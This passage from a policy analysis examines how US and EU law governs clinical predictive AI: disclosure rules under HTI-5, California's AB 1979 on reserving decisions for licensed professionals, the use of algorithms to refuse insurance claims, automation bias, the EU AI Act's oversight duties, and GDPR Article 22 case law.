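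The repeal may not be permanent. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may return to some aspects of AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, though it is unclear whether that rule would include any new disclosure requirements.

### Whether the cost moves to hospitals

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal. The American Hospital Association (AHA) supported removing duplicate requirements but asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The AHA also warned that removing the privacy and security criteria could shift risk and cost from developers to providers. ONC kept those criteria and repealed the AI disclosure requirements.

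Other hospital and clinician groups applied the cost argument directly to AI, saying that without standard disclosures, the organisation buying a tool has to do the work of vetting it. The Minnesota Department of Health compared the model card to a nutrition label and warned that providers might be unable to evaluate a tool without facts such as the demographics of its training data. In a joint letter published by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP, 2026), provider organisations shared ONC's aim of reducing the burden on frontline providers, so these commenters were not defending regulation in general.

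In response to the broader complaint that deregulation moves costs from developers to their customers, ONC reasoned that customers probably already pay for the removed functions in the price of the software. If a developer keeps charging for one of these functions, customers may see its price separately for the first time. ONC also assumed that developers would invest their savings in innovation instead of lowering their prices.

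This view is reasonable for a function such as a care-plan template, which a hospital can see, price and decline. It is weak for source attributes, because the developer knows what data it used to train a model and the hospital doesn't. If the developer stops disclosing this but charges the same fee, the hospital must also pay someone to find out, if it can find out at all.

Relying on contracts may also increase the total work. If each of the 731 hospitals that were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model spent ten hours obtaining facts that Epic could write down once, together they would spend 7,310 hours. The total would be lower if Epic reused its answers to the first few hospitals, as a sensible developer would, and if hospitals that don't value the facts didn't ask for them. But a standard form would provide the same facts without a separate request from each hospital.

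Economists have a better argument, called unravelling, for leaving disclosure to the market. The developer with the best results publishes them to win customers. Buyers then suspect every developer that stays silent, so the second best publishes too, and so on until only the worst say nothing, all without a law. The argument depends on buyers noticing when results are missing, understanding the results they see and being able to switch developers. HTI-1 made missing results easier to notice, because an empty entry on a standard form is more obvious than a sales brochure's failure to mention external validation. Switching is harder still when the model is part of the hospital's records system, which few hospitals would replace over one missing validation study.

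### What hospitals check by themselves

Even without disclosure, a hospital can compare a model's predictions with its own patients' outcomes. If most hospitals did this, the repeal would matter much less. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) examined 2,425 hospitals' responses to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the developer of their records system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on local data and only 44% for bias.

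A later ONC analysis of the 2024 survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, found that about four-fifths of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and about three-quarters for bias. The two analyses may count partial testing differently, so the real increase could be smaller. But developers did not have to supply source attributes until the end of 2024, and most hospitals were already doing some testing without them. This supports ONC's position better than the argument from missing evidence does, although the prospect of the rule may have encouraged some of the testing. The hospitals also reported on their own testing, and a "yes" could mean anything from continuous monitoring to one check at installation.

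Rates of local evaluation differed widely between hospitals in the 2023 data. Evaluation was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Independent hospitals with little money and a model from their records vendor were less likely to test it, so they have the greatest need for test results from others.

Even with enough money, a small hospital would struggle to test a model because it treats too few patients. Suppose a hospital treats 40 patients with sepsis in a year, and its model's true detection rate is 60%. By chance, the number of cases the model catches in a given year will usually fall between 18 and 30, so the hospital might measure a rate anywhere from 45% to 75%. If eight of the 40 patients belong to an ethnic minority, the model could easily catch as few as two of them or as many as seven, even if it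 is unbiased. The hospital would need many years of data to detect a serious bias, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. A developer that pools results from hundreds of hospitals could compare the groups quickly.

In the final rule, ONC extended some deadlines to 2030 because rural hospitals and other safety-net providers argued that they still depended on an older format for exchanging patient records. It made no similar concession for their dependence on AI vendors for information about models.

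### Voluntary guidance and contract terms

Hospitals that want to fill the gap have some guidance. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, joined CHAI in issuing *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends seven things:

- policies and a governance structure for AI
- privacy protection and openness with patients
- data security
- continuing checks on quality
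- confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- training for staff

The two organisations said that practical playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

A hospital that adopted all seven would be much better able to notice a failing model. But developers hold much of the information, and the guidance is addressed to hospitals and cannot oblige developers to answer questions. Hospitals can also ignore it without losing their accreditation. They can still use CHAI's model card as a template for questions to a vendor, but its entries follow the paragraphs of a federal rule that will no longer require anyone to provide that information.

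A contract can require a developer to answer questions. Drummond Group, which certifies health software, predicted in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* that contracts and market demand would often keep removed functions in use. Legal 500 advises hospitals to review their licence and service agreements for the same reason. The contract terms below would recover most of what HTI-1 provided, and some would go beyond it.

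| What the hospital needs | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Facts about the model before purchase | A completed model card, with a reason for every blank |
| Warning of changes | Notice and a revised card before each update |
| Evidence about bias | Results by age, sex, race and language, or a statement that none exist |
| Risk management | A summary of known risks, and prompt notice of faults found at other hospitals |
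| Local testing | The right to export scores and outcomes, and to share the results with other hospitals |

A large health system can probably win terms like these because a vendor would not want to lose its business. A forty-bed hospital is more likely to be offered a standard agreement with little room to negotiate. Small hospitals could negotiate as a group, as many already do for drugs and supplies. The right to share test results would let them pool the few cases each one sees. Those already in a long contract may have to wait until it is up for renewal.

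Developers may also owe some of this information under other laws. National Law Review points to nondiscrimination law and, where they apply, FDA requirements. The FDA's fourth criterion still gives developers who want their software to avoid device regulation a reason to show clinicians the basis of a recommendation. None of these gives a hospital committee the standard set of facts that HTI-1 provided.

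A hospital with enough bargaining power should also ask for usage logs for its predictive tools. HTI-1 never required them, and source attributes cannot replace them.

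## The view that the decision must be reserved for a licensed professional

People can learn how a system works from source attributes and contract terms, but nobody has to consider that information before acting on a recommendation. Nurses' unions, medical bodies and legislators in several US states want the law to require a licensed professional to make the decision personally, however accurate the software is. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law of this kind, Assembly Bill 1979 (AB 1979), on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The March version of the bill would have banned AI from every activity that requires professional judgement, but the signed version requires hospitals to take "reasonable steps" to protect that judgement.

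### Why accuracy is not supposed to matter

One argument for this view is that a licensed professional can be held accountable for the decision. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a licensed human being may practise medicine in California. A doctor must also meet the standard of care, the skill and care that a reasonably careful doctor would show in the same circumstances. The board can discipline a doctor who falls below that standard, and the patient can sue her. A program has no licence that the board could take away. If the program's output settles the decision and a doctor merely signs, she must answer for a decision she did not really make.

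The other argument is that a model estimates what usually happens to people with similar records, while a doctor also learns things about the individual patient that no record contains. For example, a man might rather accept a higher risk of stroke than take a drug that makes him too dizzy to look after his wife. A more accurate estimate of his risk would not settle whether he should take the drug.

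The California Nurses Association, the union that sponsored AB 1979, objects even to the phrase "human in the loop". According to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026), an analysis for legislators, the union argues that this arrangement leaves the real decision-making to AI while the clinician supervises or signs off. The union wants a "human in command", meaning that the clinician remains the actual decision maker. Its March fact sheet, *A.B. 1979* (2026), describes the bill as keeping patient care decisions with licensed professionals.

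The accountability argument shows that somebody must be responsible for a bad decision, but not that it must be a licensed professional. A state could hold the hospital or the developer liable for whatever the software decides, and an injured patient might find it easier to get compensation from a company than from a nurse. The argument about individual patients is stronger, at least when the decision depends on what the patient wants or on facts missing from the record. It is much weaker when the task is to find disease in a photograph of the eye.

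Supporters must also either accept that patients will sometimes do worse under this rule if the software is better than the clinician, or deny that this will happen. Mia Bonta, the legislator who wrote AB 1979, cited a 2023 experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a biased model advised them. She concluded that a human in the loop is no panacea. The clinicians in that experiment made the final decisions and could have rejected the advice. The result is therefore a good reason to keep bad models out of hospitals, but it does not show that reserving the decision for a clinician protects patients from them.

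### What each version of AB 1979 would require an inspector to prove

Every version of the bill barred hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in work that requires a licence, but the rule for licensed staff changed repeatedly. The table draws on the Assembly Committee on Health's analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026), and the Medical Board's analyses of the later texts.

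| Text | Rule for licensed work | What an inspector would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | No AI for any activity requiring professional judgement | The hospital used AI in such an activity |
| 9 April | No AI to replace professional judgement | The software took the place of judgement that a professional should have exercised |
| 23 April | No clinical decision based solely on an output, and independent judgement whenever a professional approves one | Nothing but the output contributed to the decision, or the professional approved it without judging |
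| 2 July, and as enacted | Reasonable steps so that the professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgement, and no AI performing licensed functions independently | The hospital failed to take steps it reasonably should have taken, or the software did licensed work by itself |

Suppose a nurse on a busy ward receives an alarm that a patient may have sepsis. She looks at the chart for five seconds, sees nothing that contradicts the alarm, and starts the hospital's sepsis protocol.

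The March text was easy to enforce because it banned using AI to support professional judgement as well as to replace it. An inspector could have proved a violation from the purchase records and the ward's written procedures. The alarm helps to assess a patient's condition, which the text listed among the activities requiring professional judgement, along with patient education and handovers between professionals. The hospital would therefore have broken the law even if the nurse had examined the patient for ten minutes and rejected the alarm.

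The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed the bill, arguing that the ban would cover tools used under a doctor's direct supervision, including those that warn of deterioration or summarise complex records. The California Hospital Association said such functions were built so deeply into records systems that removing them would harm the quality of hospitals' data. It added that the ban would conflict with a state requirement to share health information in real time. TechNet, a technology trade group, agreed that AI should not override clinical judgement but wanted the bill to distinguish high-risk from low-risk uses.

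The 9 April text expressed the sponsors' aim much more exactly, but an inspector could not have enforced it without knowing what the nurse thought. Her entry in the record would look the same whether she had considered the patient's temperature and blood pressure and agreed with the alarm, or had opened the chart out of habit. A coalition of doctors, hospitals and health plans complained that "replace" was so vague that the rule would amount to a ban. This was probably an exaggeration, although a cautious hospital lawyer could well have advised switching some tools off.

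Legislators then barred any clinical decision "based solely" on an output, a phrase that European data protection law also uses for automated decisions. The nurse's five seconds with the chart would be enough to comply, because her decision would then rest on both the output and the chart. The 23 April text also included a much stronger requirement, that hospitals ensure the professional exercises independent judgement when she approves a decision. To prove a violation, an inspector would have needed evidence about her thinking, such as how long she usually looks at a chart, how often she rejects an alarm, and whether she would notice an error planted as a test. Each violation could have carried a civil penalty of up to $2,500.

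In July the legislature removed the requirement that professionals exercise judgement. According to the Medical Board of California's analysis of the July text, the hospital must now take reasonable steps to ensure that they retain the ability to do so. An inspector can therefore examine working conditions at the hospital instead of trying to establish what a nurse was thinking. Staffing records show how many alarms each nurse handles in a shift, the software shows how many steps it takes to dismiss an alarm, and personnel files show what happened to nurses who dismissed them. If a nurse looked at a chart for five seconds because she had nine other alarms waiting, that is evidence against the hospital.

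The enacted rule is much easier to apply, and it places the duty on the organisation that controls staffing. But it protects only the opportunity to judge. A hospital that gives nurses plenty of time, training and authority can comply even if they accept every alarm without thinking. The law therefore addresses nominal review but does little about automation bias. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, says hospitals must ensure that the provider "exercises" independent judgement, which is closer to the abandoned April wording than to the law.

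To enforce the separate ban on AI performing licensed functions independently, an inspector would have to show that no licensed person took part in the function. A hospital could respond by producing a licensed professional's signature. Regulators and courts would have to decide how much a professional must do before the software no longer counts as acting "independently".

The final law also has a narrower scope. According to *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Sheppard, the definition of a clinical decision support system covers only systems that aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. It excludes systems for booking, payments and patient education, as long as a person would not need a licence to do the same work. In March, patient education had been on the list of activities closed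 to AI. The medical boards can discipline doctors who violate the law and can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to practising without a licence.

These changes satisfied much of the opposition. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association's final position as neutral. The Medical Board called the bill's goal "laudable" in May but took no position then. It later adopted a neutral position.

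### The vetoed protections for clinicians who disagree

A nurse may have the time and authority to reject a recommendation but still expect trouble for doing so. The California Nurses Association sponsored a second bill, AB 2575, to address this. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* presented the two bills together as a way to defend nurses' judgement and hold corporations accountable for AI.

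In April, the California State Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026) would have required hospitals to give staff written information about each decision support system they used, including notice that staff could override an output when the patient's care, professional standards or the law called for it. By June, lawmakers had weakened this requirement. As amended on 18 June, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would instead have let clinicians request a list of all such systems in use, with a summary of each one's purpose, training data, validation and performance. This information resembled the federal source attributes, except that any clinician who used the system could have asked for it.

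Under the June text, an employer also could not retaliate against a worker "based solely" on her decision to override the software's output or rely on it. A company that developed or deployed a system could not escape liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause, which in law is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's mistake and the harm.

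For example, a sepsis model might give a dying patient a low score that the nurse does not question. If the family sued, the developer could argue that the nurse should have caught the error and that her failure was the real cause of the death. AB 2575 would have barred that argument as a complete defence, but the developer could still have offered evidence that she was partly to blame.

Hospitals opposed AB 2575 to the end. In *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), the California Hospital Association said that it shared the bill's goals but that clinicians already hold full authority over care. Its *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) repeated that providers do not use AI to make care decisions. An earlier coalition letter from the association warned that the bill's requirements would take clinicians' time away from patients and make useful tools harder to adopt, especially for providers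 in vulnerable communities.

If clinicians already have full authority, a law confirming it should place very little burden on hospitals. The California Hospital Association's more serious worry, according to its summary of the bill, was that a hospital could not have disciplined a worker who overrode a system, even when a patient was harmed. The June text was narrower. It expressly preserved the worker's duty to meet the standard of care, so a hospital could have disciplined a nurse for a careless override, though it might then have had to defend the discipline before a state official.

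Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979. Holland & Knight report that he considered the "solely based on" test impractical and said that the Labor Commissioner, who would have heard complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The objection is fair, because a hospital will usually say that it dismissed a nurse for poor care and not for disagreeing with the software, and an official cannot settle the dispute without judging whether the nurse's override was good care. A revised bill could refer the clinical question to the nursing or medical board and leave the employment question to the commissioner.

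The governor's veto message did not discuss the liability provision, as Azra Bihorac notes in the Nonalgorithmic blog post *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). A later bill could therefore revive that provision separately without conflicting with his stated reasons for the veto.

Newsom also vetoed Senate Bill 903, which would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and triage in psychotherapy. He thought it too broad and objected to requiring direct approval of routine screening results. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* adds that opponents complained that clinicians would have to sign off constantly on routine AI activity. This is a weakness of reserving too many decisions, since a therapist who must approve hundreds of trivial outputs may stop reading them. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont have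 gone further than California by requiring psychotherapy to come from a qualified professional, while Utah expressly allows mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI.

Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that the unions were mostly pleased with the session, in which seven of their nine AI bills became law. But Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, said there was still work to do on human oversight in healthcare. Another of the laws signed that day, SB 503, requires developers and hospitals to look for and reduce bias in these systems.

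### Refusals of insurance cover

AB 1979 does not cover insurers' decisions about whether to pay for treatment. California had already regulated those decisions in Senate Bill 1120 (SB 1120), which passed in 2024 and took effect in January 2025. Under that law, only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may refuse, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. Software may help, but it must take account of the patient's history and circumstances and, in the words of the Assembly Committee on Health, "not supplant health care provider decision making".

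SB 1120 restricts only refusals, so an insurer may let software approve a request by itself. This makes sense as a protection for patients, who can lose treatment when an insurer mistakenly refuses a request. A mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money.

Two disputes did much to make insurers' algorithms a political issue. In March 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal company records, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx found claims in which the test did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 took about ten seconds.

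Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it reviews claims after patients have received care, so a refusal does not prevent treatment. A refusal can still leave patients with the bill. Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue. The ruling did not decide whether Cigna's reviews were adequate. Journalists reported the review times, but no court has confirmed them. If the times are right, no doctor could have read the files, and a simple program replaced clinical judgement as completely as an advanced one could have.

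The other dispute concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. In a class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients alleged that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors still recommended. UnitedHealth says the program helps staff plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

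The plaintiffs also alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of 90%, because patients who appealed won about nine times out of ten. But by the plaintiffs' own account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, or two in every 1,000 refused, and those with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal. The 90% figure is therefore very weak evidence about the other 998 refusals. It is still worrying, because some of those patients may have had equally good cases and given up.

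In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, ruling that federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two claims based on the insurance contract proceed, without deciding whether they were true, because UnitedHealth's plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The case may therefore depend on whether clinical staff and doctors actually made them. In April 2026 the Assembly Committee on Health described the suit as still moving through the courts.

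The patients in that case belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that the federal government pays to cover older and disabled people. A federal rule that took effect in 2024 requires these plans to decide medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, including her medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A doctor or other suitable professional must review a refusal before the plan issues it. In February 2024, the Medicare agency issued guidance saying that plans may use algorithms to help make decisions, but that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment. If a program predicts that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing home, the plan must still check on day 17 whether she is well enough to leave.

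Other states have since passed laws whose wording resembles the different versions of AB 1979. A 2025 Texas law prohibits using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". Maryland's 2025 law is similar to SB 1120. Arizona's, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. According to the National Law Review, similar bills are pending in Congress.

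An inspector has a much better chance of enforcing these rules against an insurer than against a hospital ward. An insurer's refusal is a single decision with a named reviewer and a recorded time, and the reviewer normally works from a file instead of examining the patient. A review time of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the file. A four-minute review proves less, because the reviewer may have spent the time looking for a reason to agree with the software.

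### When a required human makes matters worse

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that rules of this kind can do harm even if everyone obeys them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that a human keep discretion over the outcome, and some require the human's involvement to be meaningful. He argues that people are generally unable to do the checking these policies require, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable because officials can answer any criticism by pointing to the human reviewer.

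Green wrote about government agencies, but the argument also applies to hospitals. When a nurse must make the final decision, a hospital can defend its sepsis model by pointing to her role instead of showing that the model works. If she rarely catches the model's errors, patients are little safer, and the hospital faces less pressure to find a better model.

The nurse may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the nearest human, protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control. Elish drew on accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where public accounts focused more on operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

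Reserving decisions for licensed professionals could easily produce this result in medicine. The nurse who accepted the low sepsis score legally made the decision, even if the hospital gave her no time to question the score. The accountability that supporters value would then fall on the person with the least power to fix the model, and the developer could use her signature in its defence. AB 2575 would have restricted that defence.

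Supporters can reply that Green and Elish have described badly designed oversight, and that the law can provide what a reviewer needs. A right to override gives her the authority to reject an output. Protection from retaliation lets her do so without risking her job, and a limit on the superseding-cause defence makes it harder for a company to shift all its liability onto her. These protections are a good answer to Elish, but the veto removed the last two in California. AB 1979 may still help if regulators decide that "reasonable steps" include a policy against punishing clinicians for justified overrides.

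Neither bill guaranteed the reviewer any time. The legislature could have set a maximum number of alarms per nurse or cases per reviewer, as California already sets minimum ratios of nurses to hospital patients. If an insurer's doctor needs at least five minutes to read a file, she can review at most 96 in an eight-hour day, and an insurer that wants 10,000 refusals a day would have to employ at least 105 doctors or issue fewer refusals. Such a rule would be expensive, and hospitals would object that a simple alarm needs less time than a complicated one. But it would be easy to enforce and would make nominal review much less profitable.

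Green doubts that people can detect an algorithm's errors even under good conditions, so more time and authority would not fully answer his objection. He proposes that before relying on human oversight, an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the oversight works. If AB 1979 adopted this proposal, a hospital would have to show that its nurses catch bad sepsis scores before it could cite their judgement as a safeguard. The law as enacted does not require that evidence.

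## The European Union's combination of documentation, logs and human oversight

AB 1979 governs hospitals' use of alarms but not their design. Even with enough time and full authority, a nurse cannot judge a score well if she doesn't know its limits or if the screen gives her no way to reject it. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, is based on the view that no single safeguard is enough. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must build in the means of oversight and explain them. The deployer must assign competent people to use them.

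Each safeguard is meant to catch faults that the others miss. A trained nurse may notice a fault that is not recorded in the documentation, and logs may later reveal one that she missed. Supporters add that ordinary product-safety law does not address some problems peculiar to AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lists bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency among these problems.

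Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), an AI medical tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. A notified body is an independent organisation that a government designates to check products before sale. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that the MDR currently places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. A notified body must assess devices in those classes, so a sepsis score would be high-risk.

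### The duties for one sepsis score

Suppose a company sells a sepsis score to a hospital in Bologna. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company and the hospital will share the work as follows.

| Subject | The manufacturer's duty | The hospital's duty under Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Article 12) | Design the score to record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
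| Instructions (Article 13) | State the purpose, accuracy, known risks and meaning of the output | Follow the instructions |
| Oversight (Article 14) | Build in or specify ways for staff to understand, reject and stop the score | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Faults in use | Monitor the score after sale | Watch for risks, report them and suspend use if necessary |

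The logs must help the manufacturer and the hospital identify risks and monitor how the sepsis score works. The Act does not explicitly require them to include what the doctor did after seeing the score, so a manufacturer could probably comply by recording each score, the data behind it and any malfunction. The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Their logs must record who checked each match, a requirement that legislators did not extend to sepsis scores. In most cases, two people must also confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

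The instructions contain much of the same information as the American source attributes, but they must reach every deployer. Where appropriate, they must give the score's performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how the hospital can collect and read the logs.

Article 14 requires the manufacturer to supply the score in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things:

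- understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Manufacturers have a lot of freedom in how they meet the duty about automation bias. One company might add a warning to its training slides, while another might design the screen so that the doctor enters her own estimate before she sees the score. Both could claim to have enabled her to remain aware of the bias, but only the second design records what she thought beforehand.

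Article 26 makes the hospital responsible for the people who oversee the system, but it does not mention time. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time to look at a patient, but the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital that assigns one well-trained doctor to 80 alarms a night might therefore claim to comply. If the hospital substantially modifies the score or puts its own name on it, it also takes over the manufacturer's duties.

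Hospitals also already have a duty concerning their staff's AI literacy. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of it. Since the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to support its development, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, but only if the system appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The list includes emergency triage, eligibility for public healthcare, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but not medical devices in general. A patient could ask for an explanation if software ranked her in the emergency queue, but not if a sepsis score on the ward led a doctor to leave her untreated. The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk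 system is helping to make a decision about them also applies only to systems in Annex III.

### The dates, and the dispute over device law

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The delay covers the hospital's duties under Article 26 as well as the manufacturer's. A triage device that falls into both groups appears to face the earlier date, because the Omnibus makes no exception for such systems.

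Many devices will be exempt for longer. If the manufacturer sells the first unit of its sepsis score before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Hospitals that use the old model are exempt too. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A manufacturer may therefore hesitate to improve an ageing model, since the changes could make it subject to all the new duties.

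The MDR requires a manufacturer to show that its device is safe and performs as intended, and the AI Act adds requirements for logs and the means of human oversight. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) summarises official guidance that lets manufacturers use one quality system, one technical file and one assessment for both laws, as long as they meet the requirements of each.

Manufacturers still object to having to comply with two laws. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* warns of complexity and delays in reaching the market. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would make device law the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Medical devices would move from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. For products in Section B, Articles 12,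 13, 14 and 26 do not apply directly, and the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the product law.

Parliament tried a similar move through the Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of requirements in parallel, and MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade body, reports that the Council's position prevailed. Only machinery moved to Section B. But the proposal to move medical devices has since advanced in the separate MDR revision. On 3 December 2026 Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both laws and have the Commission write rules tailored to AI devices. The full Parliament was due to vote later that month, and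 negotiations with the Council would follow. Until those negotiations succeed, medical devices stay under the Act's direct duties.

Health commissioner Olivér Várhelyi defends the move on grounds of legal clarity and coherence, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate*. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned against a "sector exit" for medical devices. Its members sell assessments, so they have an interest in the outcome, as manufacturers do.

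Moving a duty from one law to another does not necessarily weaken it. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argued that Parliament's spring position left human oversight and logging intact and changed only who checked them. This is plausible for the manufacturer's duties but less convincing for the hospital's, because device law mostly regulates the companies that make and sell devices and has no obvious place for a duty to staff the oversight properly. The health committee seems to have noticed this problem, since it also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

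The Omnibus itself allows a smaller version of the same change. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws that protect people equally well can apply instead of the Act's requirements. It may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the manufacturer's duties on logs, instructions and oversight. Article 26 is not among them, so the hospital's duties would still apply.

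AboutPharma reports that the MDR revision would also move some software for non-serious conditions down to class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. That software would no longer need a notified body, so it would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act unless it appeared in Annex III. A sepsis score would stay in a higher class because sepsis can be fatal.

### When a score is already a decision

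Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so this European safeguard does not have to wait until 2028. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The exceptions are narrower when a decision uses health data, and the hospital then needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

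In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder to argue that a human signature takes a decision outside Article 22 because the decision is then no longer solely automated. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only a general outline, arguing that it had merely supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

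The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges also saw a gap in the applicant's protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

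The judgment concerned loans, so extending it to hospitals is an inference. Parts of the reasoning apply easily, since a sepsis score, like a credit score, estimates something about a person from her data, and the treatment that follows can affect her far more than a refused loan. The gap in protection is usually smaller than in lending, because the hospital both runs the score and treats the patient, so she can question it directly. Whether the judgment would extend to a hospital score depends mostly on how strongly the doctor draws on it.

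For a sepsis alarm, the answer may differ between high and low scores. In Wong and colleagues' study, most flagged patients did not have sepsis, so a doctor who examines each one will often disagree with the alarm and isn't drawing strongly on it. But if nobody considers sepsis in patients with low scores, the score determines what happens to nearly all of them. A court would still have to accept that failing to examine someone is a "decision". The retina software is an easier case. If a general practitioner cannot read the photograph and refers every patient with a positive result and none with a negative one, his position is very close to the bank's.

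Under this test, doctors who follow a score closely draw strongly on it, whether they do so because it is excellent or because they have stopped thinking. A hospital with a very accurate score could therefore have more difficulty under Article 22 than one with a mediocre score that doctors often reject. The first hospital would also need explicit consent or a suitable law, and a patient with sepsis may be too ill to consent. Courts may hesitate to extend SCHUFA this far for that reason.

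The Court said more about explanations in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the details were trade secrets, it had to show them to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

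For a hospital patient, such an explanation might be that a slightly higher temperature would have triggered the alarm. But the right applies only if the decision was solely automated. If the doctor in Bologna gave the score some weight but made up her own mind, the patient cannot use this right, and cannot use Article 86 either, because the score is not in Annex III. If the doctor signed without thinking, the patient might have the right under SCHUFA, but would first have to show that the doctor did so.

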